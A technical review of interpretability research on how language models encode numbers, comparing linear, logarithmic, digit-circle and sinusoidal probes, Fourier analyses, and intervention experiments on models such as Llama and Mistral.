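Suppose a probe could tell only how many digits a number has. Its best guess for every three-digit number would be about 475, whether the number was 120 or 980. If numbers of each length are evenly spread, the typical error (the root mean square) is 0.85 in log₂ units, or a factor of 1.8. Yet over the whole set, from two to ten digits, log₂ x has a standard deviation of 8.6. The R² is therefore

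1 − (0.85 / 8.6)² = 0.99

A second probe has a typical error of 0.1 in log₂ units, which is about 7% of the number. Its R² is 1 − (0.1 / 8.6)² = 0.9999. But to be within 1% of the true number, a prediction must have an error of at most about 0.0144 in log₂ units (log₂ 1.01), a seventh of the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 11% of the probe's predictions are that close.

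The table adds some further cases for the same mix of lengths.

| What the probe recovers | Typical error in log₂ x | R² for log₂ x | Predictions within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of digits only | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Number of digits and first digit | 0.13 | 0.9998 | 11% |
| log₂ x with a normal error of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 11% |
| log₂ x with a normal error of 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.999994 | 50% |
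| Number of digits and first two digits | 0.013 | 0.999998 | over 80% |

The two measures differ because R² compares the error with the spread of the targets, whereas the 1% margin is the same for any set of numbers. When the numbers cover nine powers of ten, the spread is so wide that even a large error is small by comparison. For three-digit numbers alone, the spread is only 0.85. The probe with an error of 0.1 would then have an R² of 0.986, and the probe that uses only the number of digits would have an R² of 0, although neither would be less precise than before.

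The probes that Zhu and colleagues trained were quite imprecise by this standard. Fewer than half of their predictions were within 1% of the correct value, so they did worse than a probe that recovered the number of digits and the first two digits. The exact-match score is even stricter. If a probe's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.021, half of its predictions would be within 1%, but only about 7% would round to the correct whole number, and most of those would be for two-digit numbers. A probe can therefore estimate size fairly well and still have an exact-match rate below 5%.

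### More than the number of digits

The number of digits alone can produce an R² of 0.99, so a high R² does not show that the hidden states contain any finer information. To test for finer information, Zhu and colleagues ran a control experiment. For each question, they generated a random number with as many digits as the two numbers in the question and trained a probe to predict it. The hidden states contain no information about this random number except its length. Probes for the real numbers consistently had a lower squared error, so they must have recovered more than length.

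Probes for the second number in each question provided another check. Before that number appeared in the text, they did about as well as probes for the random number. This makes sense because the first number already reveals the length of the second.

More precise information about a number's value seems to build up over the layers. At layer 2 of Llama-2, the predictions formed one horizontal band for each number length, much as they would if the probe recovered only the number of digits. By layer 10, they followed the true values closely, but they became noisier again in the late layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models first estimate a number roughly from its length and then refine the estimate. This is plausible for Llama-2, which processes each digit as a separate token, because information about the earlier digits has to reach the last digit's token before a probe can recover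 the full value there.

Zhu and colleagues also probed eight-digit numbers for the value of the digits read so far, such as 12 and then 123 for 12345678. The R² stayed roughly constant from the first digit to the last, while the share of predictions within 1% of the true value fell sharply. If each position had its own probe, the probe could not have used the number of digits to predict the value, because that number was the same for every example. But the first digit alone explains about 98% of the variance in log x among numbers of the same length, so a probe can easily reach a high R² here too.

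The test questions in these experiments were new, but the short numbers in them had often appeared in training. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, so with about 800 training questions for that length, almost all of them would have appeared as the first number in a training question. The expected share is about 59% for three-digit numbers and about 9% for four-digit numbers. Part of the success with short numbers could therefore come from memorizing particular values. For longer numbers, repetition is too rare to matter.

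### Mixed notation and scientific text

Zhu and colleagues' questions all had the same form and contained only whole numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used more varied text in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They again trained ridge probes for log₂ x at the last token of each number, this time on seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B.

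Their synthetic questions asked which of two numbers is larger, one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, as in 580 and 5.7 × 10². The numbers had two to nine digits before the decimal point. They used 8,000 of the 11,200 questions for training. For natural text, they used 5,000 numerals from scientific papers, written either as decimals or in scientific notation.

The results for Mistral-7B were as follows.

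| Text | R² for log₂ x | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions, both notations | above 0.998 | 2.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.51 | 19.06% |

The exponent could account for part of the first result. A number in scientific notation normally ends with its exponent, so the last token already gives the order of magnitude. For numbers of two to nine digits, the order of magnitude alone would produce an R² of about 0.988. The probe's R² is above 0.998, which leaves less than a sixth as much variance unexplained, so the probe recovers a good deal more than the exponent.

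The errors were probably very uneven. An R² of 0.998 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 27%, more than ten times the median error of 2.3%. Unless the R² was much closer to 1 than that, most predictions were good and a few were far off. The pattern is clearer in the scientific papers. If the errors there followed a normal distribution, an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19% would mean that the numerals typically differed from their average by a factor of only about 1.4, which is implausible for numbers from thousands of passages. So the probe must estimate many of these numbers fairly well and miss others by a wide margin.

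Yuchi and colleagues offer one explanation for the difference between the two kinds of text. A number in a paper can be a measurement, a statistical result or something else, and a model might represent the size of each kind of number in different dimensions. A single probe would then be too simple. They also acknowledge that the 2.3% error is possible only because the probes are overfitted to a specific form of question.

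Probes transferred poorly between notations even within the synthetic questions. A probe trained on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. But a probe trained on both worked well on both. So there is a common direction for size, but training on one notation does not find it because many other directions predict size equally well within that notation. The same could be true of probes trained only on addition problems.

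*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that the type of text also matters for another kind of probe, tested in Llama 3.2 1B. Probes trained on mathematical prompts did poorly on ordinary text, but probes trained on ordinary text worked on both.

### What the probes recover and what the models answer

Yuchi and colleagues then checked whether the models could use the sizes that the probes recovered. Comparing the regression probe's predictions for two numbers showed which was larger when the numbers were far apart. This method became less accurate when they differed by less than a factor of 2, and was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. Errors of 2.3% would seldom reverse the order of numbers that differ by 10%, so presumably the probes for the other models were noisier than Mistral's, or the errors for the two notations were in different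 directions.

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict directly whether the first number was larger. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate than comparing two predicted values when the numbers were of similar size. Those models must therefore have more precise information about the numbers than the probe for log₂ x recovers.

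The models' written answers were far less accurate than the classifier's predictions. The table shows the percentage of correct comparisons. The models answered once after seeing one worked example in the prompt and again after fine-tuning on the 8,000 training questions.

| Model | Linear classifier | Written answer, one example | Written answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 |
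| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 |

The difference between the first two columns exaggerates how much information the models encode but fail to use in their answers. The classifier was trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while the models were given one example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was the correct answer in that example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 always chose the first. These models were copying the position of the answer instead of comparing sizes. More examples helped every model, and all of them could already compare numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation.

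Once the models had trained on the same questions as the classifier, the average gap fell from 39 percentage points to about 5, and Llama-3.1's answers became more accurate than its classifier. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised the answers' average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%. Adding the error of the probe for log₂ x did not help, perhaps because that probe was already very accurate on these questions. Making the logarithm easier to read out therefore does not reliably improve comparisons.

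Zhu and colleagues found a related gap in addition problems. The sum of the two input numbers predicted by their probes was never exact but was usually close. Some of the models' own answers to eight-digit problems were wildly wrong. A few such answers greatly increase the average squared error, so the comparison favours the probes, which give smooth estimates and cannot drop a digit. Probes could also recover the models' own answers, even incorrect ones, though less accurately than the input numbers. For the longest sums in Llama-2-7B, these predictions looked almost random.

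### Raw values and logarithms on the same hidden states

None of these results shows whether a linear probe can recover x itself over a wide range. A direct test would fit one probe to x and another to log x on the same hidden states, then evaluate both on held-out numbers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported this test on a language model's hidden states.

Such a test would be informative for the lengths that Zhu and colleagues used, because a probe for x would have an R² of only about 0.30 if the hidden states contained only log x. But R² alone would not be enough to judge success, because it depends almost entirely on the errors for the largest numbers. A probe that predicted 0 for every number of up to eight digits, and predicted the rest exactly, would have an R² of 0.9999. The study would need to report the errors for each length separately.

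Some studies have used only raw values. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), the model had to continue number sequences, and probes predicted the last number in the sequence and a difference that the model needed to compute the next one. The probes used ordinary least squares, with 4,500 training examples and 500 held-out ones. The difference was easy to read out at all layers, while the last number became harder to read out in later layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels served as a control for overfitting.

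These results show that linear probes can predict some raw values well in the sequences tested, but the underlying scale may not be linear, because a linear fit to log x alone can give a high R² for x over a short range. A similar doubt applies to the embedding probes of Davies and colleagues.

Another design avoids the choice between x and log x. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses a probe with two parts. One classifies the order of magnitude and the other predicts the finer value, so the second part does not have to cover many powers of ten with one set of weights. The probe predicts the number that a model is about to produce when it continues a series of measurements. Its accuracy for the order of magnitude was above 90%, and its finer predictions were also accurate for series with values between −1 and 1. These results are compatible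 with either a linear or a logarithmic scale within each power of ten.

Kadlčík and colleagues came closest to the missing test. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. They worked with input embeddings, which do not depend on the surrounding text. One of their probes predicted x directly, with the usual formula h·w + b. Another predicted

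x = exp(h·w + b) − 1

which makes log(x + 1) the quantity with the linear readout. They divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on the other 19. This prevented the probes from succeeding by memorising values, a risk that the short numbers in the addition problems do not rule out.

Kadlčík and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it rounded to the right whole number. This is a strict test of precision but a poor test of scale, because a probe whose predictions were all exactly 2 too high would score 0 even though it preserved the order and spacing of the numbers perfectly. The researchers also concentrated on a third probe, based on sine waves, which consistently outperformed the other two. They did not set out to determine whether linear probes work better for x or for its logarithm.

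They conclude that the sine-wave probe's success contradicts the finding of Zhu and colleagues that models encode numbers linearly. Its success does show that a linear probe misses much of the available precision. However, a hidden state can contain both a rough linear encoding of log x and a more precise periodic one, so the sine-wave probe's better score does not rule out the linear encoding.

The follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the comparison to hidden states from ordinary text, with separate numbers for training and testing. Its baselines included the type of probe that Zhu and colleagues used, and sine-wave probes again performed best. The paper compared types of probe and did not isolate the effect of choosing x or log x as the target. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) also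 failed to recover whole values exactly. Their probes for numbers up to 2,000 were right less than 1% of the time on held-out numbers.

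## Probes that read digits and periodic patterns

Levy and Geva's probes failed to recover whole values from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but their probes for individual digits were accurate enough to reconstruct over 90% of the numbers exactly from the same hidden states. A hidden state can therefore determine a number exactly without giving it a precise position on a number line.

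### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva placed the ten digits around a circle, 36° apart, and trained a circular probe for each digit position. For a digit t, the probe has two targets:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

For each digit, two lists of weights, one for the cosine and one for the sine, turn the hidden state into a point in a plane. Dividing the point's angle by 36° gives the digit, so the angles for 375 are 108°, 252° and 180°. Converting the point to an angle is the only nonlinear step, and it involves no training. The cosine and sine of each digit's angle can therefore be read out linearly, even if x cannot.

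Rounding each angle to the nearest digit makes exact recovery possible. An error of 10° in each angle leaves all the digits correct, because adjacent digits are 36° apart. If one circle held every value from 0 to 1,999, the same error would shift the estimate by about 56.

Levy and Geva fed the models each number from 1 to 2,000 on its own, took the hidden state at the last token and held out 200 numbers. They also wrote the numbers in other bases and trained probes for those digits. The table shows how often the probes got every digit of a held-out number right. The averages start at layer 3 because information from earlier tokens takes a few layers to reach the last one.

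| What the probes predict | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in base 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Digits in base 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| Digits in base 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| Digits in base 11 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| Whole value on one circle | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The whole-value probe had a much harder task because neighbouring values were only 0.18° apart, so its angle had to be 200 times as precise as the angle for a decimal digit. Bases 9 and 11 are a fairer comparison, since they need about as many digits as base 10 and tolerate similar errors. A probe that derived the higher digits from a number's approximate size and picked the last one at random would score about 11% in base 9 and 9% in base 11, close to the results for Llama.

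The base-5 result suggests that the hidden states contain more than one circle per decimal digit. The last base-5 digit goes round its circle twice while the last decimal digit goes round once. No linear function of the decimal circle can produce the base-5 circle, so the hidden states must also contain a component that repeats every 5 numbers.

Levy and Geva trained the probes only on numerals, but they also worked to some extent on number words. In Llama, accuracy on "zero" to "fifty" reached 68.6% at the best layer, so the digit code is not just a copy of the written characters.

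Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changing the hidden state of the first number at layer 3. They reversed the hidden state's components along a probe's two directions, which moves a digit to the opposite side of the circle. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer for 15% of numbers when they changed the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. Moving the hidden state along a linear value direction, as Zhu and colleagues had done, gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time.

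Another 32% to 40% of answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. This is weaker evidence for the hundreds digit, because a random number below 1,000 would be within 100 of the target about 19% of the time. For the units digit, half of all answers were exact or close, which chance cannot explain.

The intervention was also strong, since Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The digit directions clearly affect the output, but the low rate of exact answers suggests that the model also represents the digits in another form, or had already passed them on before layer 3. Levy and Geva mention both possibilities.

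### Distances between 19, 20 and 29

The number 19 is closer in value to 20 than to 29, but it shares its last digit with 29 and has no digit in common with 20 in the same position. The last column below gives the distances in a hypothetical hidden state that contains only two circles of radius 1, one for the tens digit and one for the units digit.

| Pair | Difference | Difference in log₁₀ | Digits that differ | Distance on two circles |
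|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and 20 | 1 | 0.022 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 20 and 29 | 9 | 0.161 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 19 and 29 | 10 | 0.184 | 1 | 0.62 |

The two numbers closest in value are the furthest apart on the circles. 20 and 29 are close together there because 9 and 0 are neighbours on a circle. For these three numbers, the distances on the circles have a rank correlation of −0.87 with both the linear and the logarithmic predictions, yet circular probes would recover all three exactly.

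A model that works with digits should also make errors in individual digits, and Llama 3 8B does. When Levy and Geva asked it to add seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that used a noisy number line would give many answers that were off by 1 or 2.

### Probes built from sine waves

The sinusoidal probe reads the whole number at once instead of digit by digit. Kadlčík and colleagues developed it for input embeddings, where it was almost perfectly accurate for several models, though OLMo 2 32B was an exception. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applied it to hidden states. This paper appears to be another version of *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, and the two share several results, so they are not independent evidence.

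The probe gives every whole number n from 0 to 999 a score and chooses the highest:

score(n) = (W_in h) · (W_out s(n))

s(n) = (sin ω₁n, cos ω₁n, sin ω₂n, cos ω₂n, …)

Here h is the hidden state, and W_in and W_out are learned matrices. The vector s(n) contains the values at n of sine and cosine waves with fixed, exponentially spaced frequencies ω. Because s(n) is defined for every number, the sinusoidal probe can identify numbers missing from its training data, unlike an ordinary classifier, which learns separate weights for each number.

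A few waves are enough to identify a number. Suppose the hidden state contains only waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000, all equally strong. The score of a candidate that differs from the true number by Δ is then

cos(2πΔ/10) + cos(2πΔ/100) + cos(2πΔ/1,000)

The true number scores 3. Candidates off by 1, 10 or 100 all score 2.81, and one off by 5 scores only 0.95. Noise would therefore cause errors of 100 about as often as errors of 1, a pattern much like that of the errors in Llama's sums.

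Štefánik and colleagues tested the probe on six models of different sizes from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. They took text from mathematical problems, dates, medical codes and recipes, and replaced the numbers with random ones from 0 to 999 so that the context gave no clue to their size. They trained a separate probe for each layer and held out 100 numbers for testing. Accuracy exceeded 90% for most combinations of model and layer, and 70% for all but three. Most results below 80% came from a model's first or last layer.

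The middle layers seem to encode numbers in the same way. In all three models that Štefánik and colleagues tested this way, a probe trained on all layers but one was 95% to 100% accurate on the omitted layer, unless it was the first or last. Within each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the output of the attention step retained little of the pattern. The model preserved the number mainly by adding each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input.

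The probe can also use information about size, because waves with long periods can add up to a smooth curve such as log x.

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover each earlier token of a multi-token number from the hidden state at the last token. They used news articles with numbers of two to six tokens, up to 10¹⁸. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was 99% for the token just before the last. It dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places back, which is the first token of a six-token number and matters most for its size. The hidden state may still contain a rough estimate of size that this probe cannot recover.

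### Fourier spikes and readable remainders

A Fourier analysis looks for periodic patterns without training a probe. For the embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to N − 1, the power at period T is

‖(1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πi n/T)‖²

A spike is a period at which the power is much higher than at nearby periods. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These included transformers such as Llama 3, other kinds of language model such as Mamba, and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. Even a count of how often each number appears in the training text had the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers more often.

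How often a number occurs doesn't determine its last digit, since numbers ending in 3 and 7 may be equally common. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers to predict the remainder when a number is divided by T, which is the last digit when T = 10. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification.

All the systems in the table below learned from the same 10 billion tokens of web text, apart from the changes described, and all had the three spikes.

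| System | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network | 78 |
| Transformer that never processed two numbers together | 45 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| Transformer trained with numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Transformer trained with numbers drawn at random by frequency | about 0 |
| LSTM, an older type of recurrent network | about 0 |

How often each number occurs is evidently enough to produce spikes, but the last digit is readable only if the network has information from the surrounding text and can learn it. The LSTM even had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

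A Fourier spectrum can show a pattern that a probe cannot read. This is independent of the opposite problem with RSA, which also summarizes all the numbers but can miss a feature that a probe reads easily.

Fu and colleagues prove that power at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear readout of the remainder modulo T. To prove necessity, they show that the total power at period 10 and its harmonics (10/2, 10/3 and so on) equals N times the variance among the average embeddings for the ten last digits. If that power is zero, all ten averages are the same. Their classifier, logistic regression, then fits its training data best with all its weights at zero, so it does no better than chance.

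Their theorem is too strong because it makes this claim about all linear classifiers. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups have an average position of 0, so there is no power at period 2. But a classifier that labels negative positions as even and positive positions as odd is right for four of the six numbers.

To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues place each number on a line at

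e(n) = A·(last digit) + B·(the rest of the number)

where "the rest" of 578 is 57. The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on A. With A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) is simply n, an ordinary number line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, but all ten last digits recur throughout the line. For the numbers from 0 to 999, its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10.9%.

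An ordinary number line has power at period 10 but no visible spike, because the power at nearby periods is about the same. With noisy data, there can be a clear spike even when a probe rarely identifies the last digit correctly. Suppose the last digits lie on a circle of radius 1, and each of 1,000 numbers is shifted along both axes by random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The Fourier sum combines all 1,000 numbers, so most of the noise cancels and the spike is about 11 times as high as its surroundings. A probe has to classify each number separately and would be right only about 13% of the time.

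Similarly, the LSTM's embeddings for numbers with the same last digit vary so much that the variation hides the differences between digits. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced the problem and raised κ for the last digit to 39.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. One task used numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into tokens of up to three digits. The other used only numbers and sums below 1,000, each a single token. A circular probe for the last digit was 84% accurate on the embeddings from the nine-digit task and 11% accurate on those from the three-digit task, compared with 10% for guessing.

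The difference comes from how the sums are split. In the nine-digit task, the model computes each group of the answer by adding two groups plus any carry and keeping only the last three digits. It therefore has to learn remainders after division by 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000, such as 2, 5 and 10. In the three-digit task, the sums never exceed 999, so an ordinary number line would work just as well. The three-digit model also lacked spikes at 2, 5 and 10, so the two measures agree here.

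The two measures also agree in large pretrained models. Fu and colleagues tested single-token numbers in eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and κ for the last digit was above 99 in all of them. Classifiers for the remainder after division by 7, which depends on every digit, failed on most of the models but reached a κ of 84 on DeepSeek-V3.

For numbers up to 999,999, κ for the last three digits was 88 to 92 in the Llama models. This is weaker evidence that the models combine tokens, because the last token of any six-digit number in Llama already contains all three digits.

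The Llama-3-8B embeddings also allowed perfect classification of numbers as odd or even. This may explain some of the near misses in Levy and Geva's intervention. Reversing the circle for a digit of 7 should turn it into 2, but a separate feature for odd and even would still indicate an odd digit. The model might then output 1 or 3.

### The periodicity check that did not run

Cacioli registered a test for periodic patterns in whatever the linear, logarithmic and power-law formulas left unexplained. The test would run only if, for at least one model and type of quantity, these formulas explained less than 20% of the variance in distances in most of the upper layers. The lowest reported R² was 0.68, so the test never ran. Cacioli writes that there was "no evidence of residual periodic encoding", which is true only because the study did not look for any.

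The abstract calls the same 0.68 an RSA correlation rather than an R². Either way, the result would not have met the condition for running the test, since a correlation of 0.68 corresponds to an R² of about 0.46.

The condition treats a periodic code as an alternative to a smooth scale, but a model can have both. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for log₁₀ x and three circles of radius 0.1, one each for the hundreds, tens and units digits. For a log-uniform sample from 1 to 1,000, the circles account for less than 4% of the variance. Over Cacioli's 26 numbers, the logarithmic formula would fit the distances with an R² above 0.99, so the test would not run on this hidden state either.

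With noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each coordinate, circular probes would still recover all three digits correctly about 99% of the time. For a number near 500, an estimate from the logarithmic coordinate alone would have a typical error of 12 and would round to the correct number less than 4% of the time. A good fit to the distances therefore does not rule out the circles, just as it does not rule out other decodable features that have little variance.

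Running the test on the 26 numbers would not have settled the question, because nearly all of those from 10 up end in 0, and a feature that repeats every 10 would hardly vary among them. A better test would use every number from 0 to 999, remove the smooth trend from the hidden states and look for periods of 2, 5 and 10 in what is left.

Other researchers have already found such features in models from the same families as Cacioli's two main models, which are instruction-tuned. Levy and Geva read decimal digits from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Fu and colleagues read the last digit from Llama 3 8B.

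These findings are consistent with Cacioli's main result that size dominates the distances over a wide range. If the hidden states contained only circles of equal size for the digits, 1 would be equally far from 10, 100 and 1,000. That could not produce the close match between Llama's distances and the logarithmic matrix. The hidden states must also contain something that grows with size, even if part of it is only the number of digits. Digit count explained a smaller share of the variance than log-magnitude did.

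Both findings can hold because the relative effects of size and digits depend on how far apart two numbers are. In the imaginary hidden state with a logarithm and three small circles, the logarithm accounts for almost all of the distance between 1 and 1,000. Between 500 and 501, the logarithm changes by only 0.0009, but the point on the units circle moves by 0.06.

Plots by Levy and Geva suggest a similar arrangement in Llama 3 8B. In the first two principal components at layer 2, the numbers from 0 to 999 form a half circle in order of size, with a second half circle for the numbers below 100. A circle for the tens digit appears only in a separate plot for layer 5, for which they averaged over all numbers with the same tens digit to remove the dominant effect of the hundreds.

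If real hidden states encode numbers this way, probes can recover the exact number from its digits, whether or not the logarithm is nearly linear over short ranges.

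## Interventions and behavioural tests

A successful probe for digits or logarithms shows that a hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* concludes from its probes only that the next layer could learn to extract a number's size. To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene on its hidden states or study which questions it answers correctly. Interventions have shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its curve for character counts and that the digit circles in Llama 3 8B affect its answers. The evidence that models use a single magnitude, on any scale, is weaker.

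### Addition problems

Zhu and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention on Mistral-7B, using four-digit addition problems that the model usually answered correctly. In the first, they replaced hidden states with those from a second run in which the first number was 9999. In one example, they replaced states at layer 8 for the problem 5678 + 1234.

| Digit whose hidden state they replaced | Model's answer | Change |
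|---|---|---|
| None | 6,912 | |
| 5 | 10,912 | +4,000 |
| 6 | 7,212 | +300 |
| 7 | 6,932 | +20 |
| 8 | 6,913 | +1 |
| All four | 11,233 | +4,321 |

Each replacement changed the answer as if only that digit had become a 9. The replacement for the 8 is the most informative because it came from the end of 9999, where a probe can recover the whole number's value. If the model had added that value, its answer would have been about 11,233, but the answer rose by only 1. At this layer, the model seems to add digits rather than whole values. Neither a linear nor a logarithmic number line would produce this result.

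These figures come from a single problem. Zhu and colleagues also report that replacing the last digit in early layers had a larger effect than expected, which they could not explain. The model may also use approximate information about a number's size in other tasks, such as estimation.

In the second kind of intervention, Zhu and colleagues shifted the hidden states in the direction of the weights of a probe for the model's own answer. They added a vector of length 2 at six consecutive layers, for every token the model generated, and counted a success if the answer became larger. The best result was 73%, at layers 14 to 19. Random changes would raise only about half of the answers, so the effect depends on the direction of the shift. Shifting the hidden states the opposite way lowered the answer with similar success.

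This tests the direction of the change but not the scale. For 2936 + 3519, the intervention changed the answer from 6,455 to 12,515. That is an increase of 6,060 or a factor of 1.94, and one example cannot show whether the effect is additive or multiplicative. The intervention may not act on the size of the whole number. Zhu and colleagues repeated it for every token, so a direction that only made larger digits more likely would also have raised the answers.

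Zhu and colleagues also tried to control the size of the change by scaling the push so that the probe's output would rise by a chosen amount, but the model kept giving its original answer. They suggest that pushing the hidden state in a straight line moves it out of the region the model can use, and that a rotation might work better.

Pushes at layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and pushes at layers 25 to 30 changed nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest in an appendix that the number encoding in late layers is "simply remembered but not used". Cacioli quotes these words to support a similar finding but attributes them to the section on replacing hidden states. In that section, Zhu and colleagues write that the model has "memorized" values without having "used" them, but they are referring to tokens that are not part of a number, such as the words of the question. Probes could recover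 the numbers from those tokens, but replacing their hidden states had almost no effect on the sum, except at the last token of the prompt.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) also supports examining digits separately. It divides a hidden state into a part that directly affects the next digit the model writes and a part that does not. Swapping only the second part barely changed the probability of that digit (0.963 before and 0.965 after) but affected later digits. An intervention can therefore change one digit of an answer without changing another, so a larger answer does not necessarily mean that the intervention moved the model's representation along a number line.

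### Comparing quantities

Cacioli also tested whether the models' judgments follow Weber's law. In the main task, the models had to say which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", represents the larger quantity. There were 1,500 pairs, with ratios from 1.05 to 3. The results include a Weber fraction, the smallest relative difference at which a person or model can tell two quantities apart. A fraction of 0.2 means that the quantities must differ by about 20%. Cacioli gives 0.10 to 0.25 as the human range.

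| Model | Accuracy | What predicted accuracy better | Weber fraction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | Ratio | 0.201 | 0.039 to 0.360 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | Ratio | 0.179 | 0.037 to 1.533 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.8% | Absolute difference | 0.529 | Not given |

The intervals are too wide to show that Llama and Qwen resemble people. Qwen's covers thresholds from about 4% to 153%.

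A Weber fraction of 0.2 also describes Llama's answers poorly. On a standard model of noisy judgment, a person who judges 75% of pairs correctly when the quantities differ by 20% would be right about 57% of the time when they differ by 5%, and almost always when one is three times the other. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 89.2% over the same range, so it did better than the model predicts on the hard pairs and worse on the easy ones. Something other than a noisy sense of size must have caused many of the errors, perhaps the wording of the expressions.

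All three models had logarithmic distances between numbers, but only two showed the expected dependence on ratios. Even that dependence would not establish a logarithmic scale, because a linear scale whose noise grows with the size of the number predicts it too, as Dehaene explained for people. Mistral depended on absolute difference, as a linear scale with constant noise would produce, although the distances between its hidden states are far from linear.

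Cacioli's explanation is that Mistral has a suitable representation but cannot use it for comparisons, since it scored 50% on pairs of ordinary numerals. But in the same paper's intervention experiment, the two main models scored 97.6% and 99.4% on numeral comparisons. Mistral also scored 86.3% when the quantities appeared in a short context, and its accuracy did depend on the ratio in that case. The 50% result seems more likely to be due to the prompt than to a general inability to compare.

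Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations or lengths, even though their representations of both were spaced logarithmically. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the geometry does not guarantee competence. However, the pairs mixed units, such as days and years, so the models may have failed at converting them. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this problem arose, but did not.

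### A push at early and late layers

To test whether the models use magnitude in these comparisons, Cacioli fitted a ridge probe for the logarithm to the 26 averaged hidden states and shifted hidden states along the probe's weights. Cacioli then measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed, using ten random directions as a control. The registered test used numerals and failed because the models' near-perfect accuracy left little room for change. The following results come from an exploratory repeat with expressions such as "three dozen".

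| Model and layer | Change in probability | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (strongest logarithmic geometry) | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (strongest logarithmic geometry) | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

Cacioli concludes that early layers use magnitude to compare numbers, while the late layers with the clearest logarithmic pattern do not. The effects are small, at most 2.8 percentage points. The late effect in Llama is also uncertain, because it is 0.001 in Cacioli's table but 0.011 in the discussion. The discussion also lists an effect of 0.009 for random directions, and dividing 0.011 by 0.009 gives the ratio of 1.22. If 0.011 is correct, the late effect was about 40% of the early one, rather than the 4% implied by the table. In Mistral, the effect relative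 to random directions hardly differed between the two layers.

A simpler explanation could also account for the difference between layers. When Zhu and colleagues replaced hidden states in Mistral, replacing those of the number tokens changed the sum mainly before layer 14, and replacing those of the prompt's last token changed it mainly after layer 20. By layer 20, the model had presumably copied the relevant information from the number tokens to the last token. If Cacioli pushed the hidden states of number tokens, a push at layer 23 would have come too late to matter, whatever scale the model uses.

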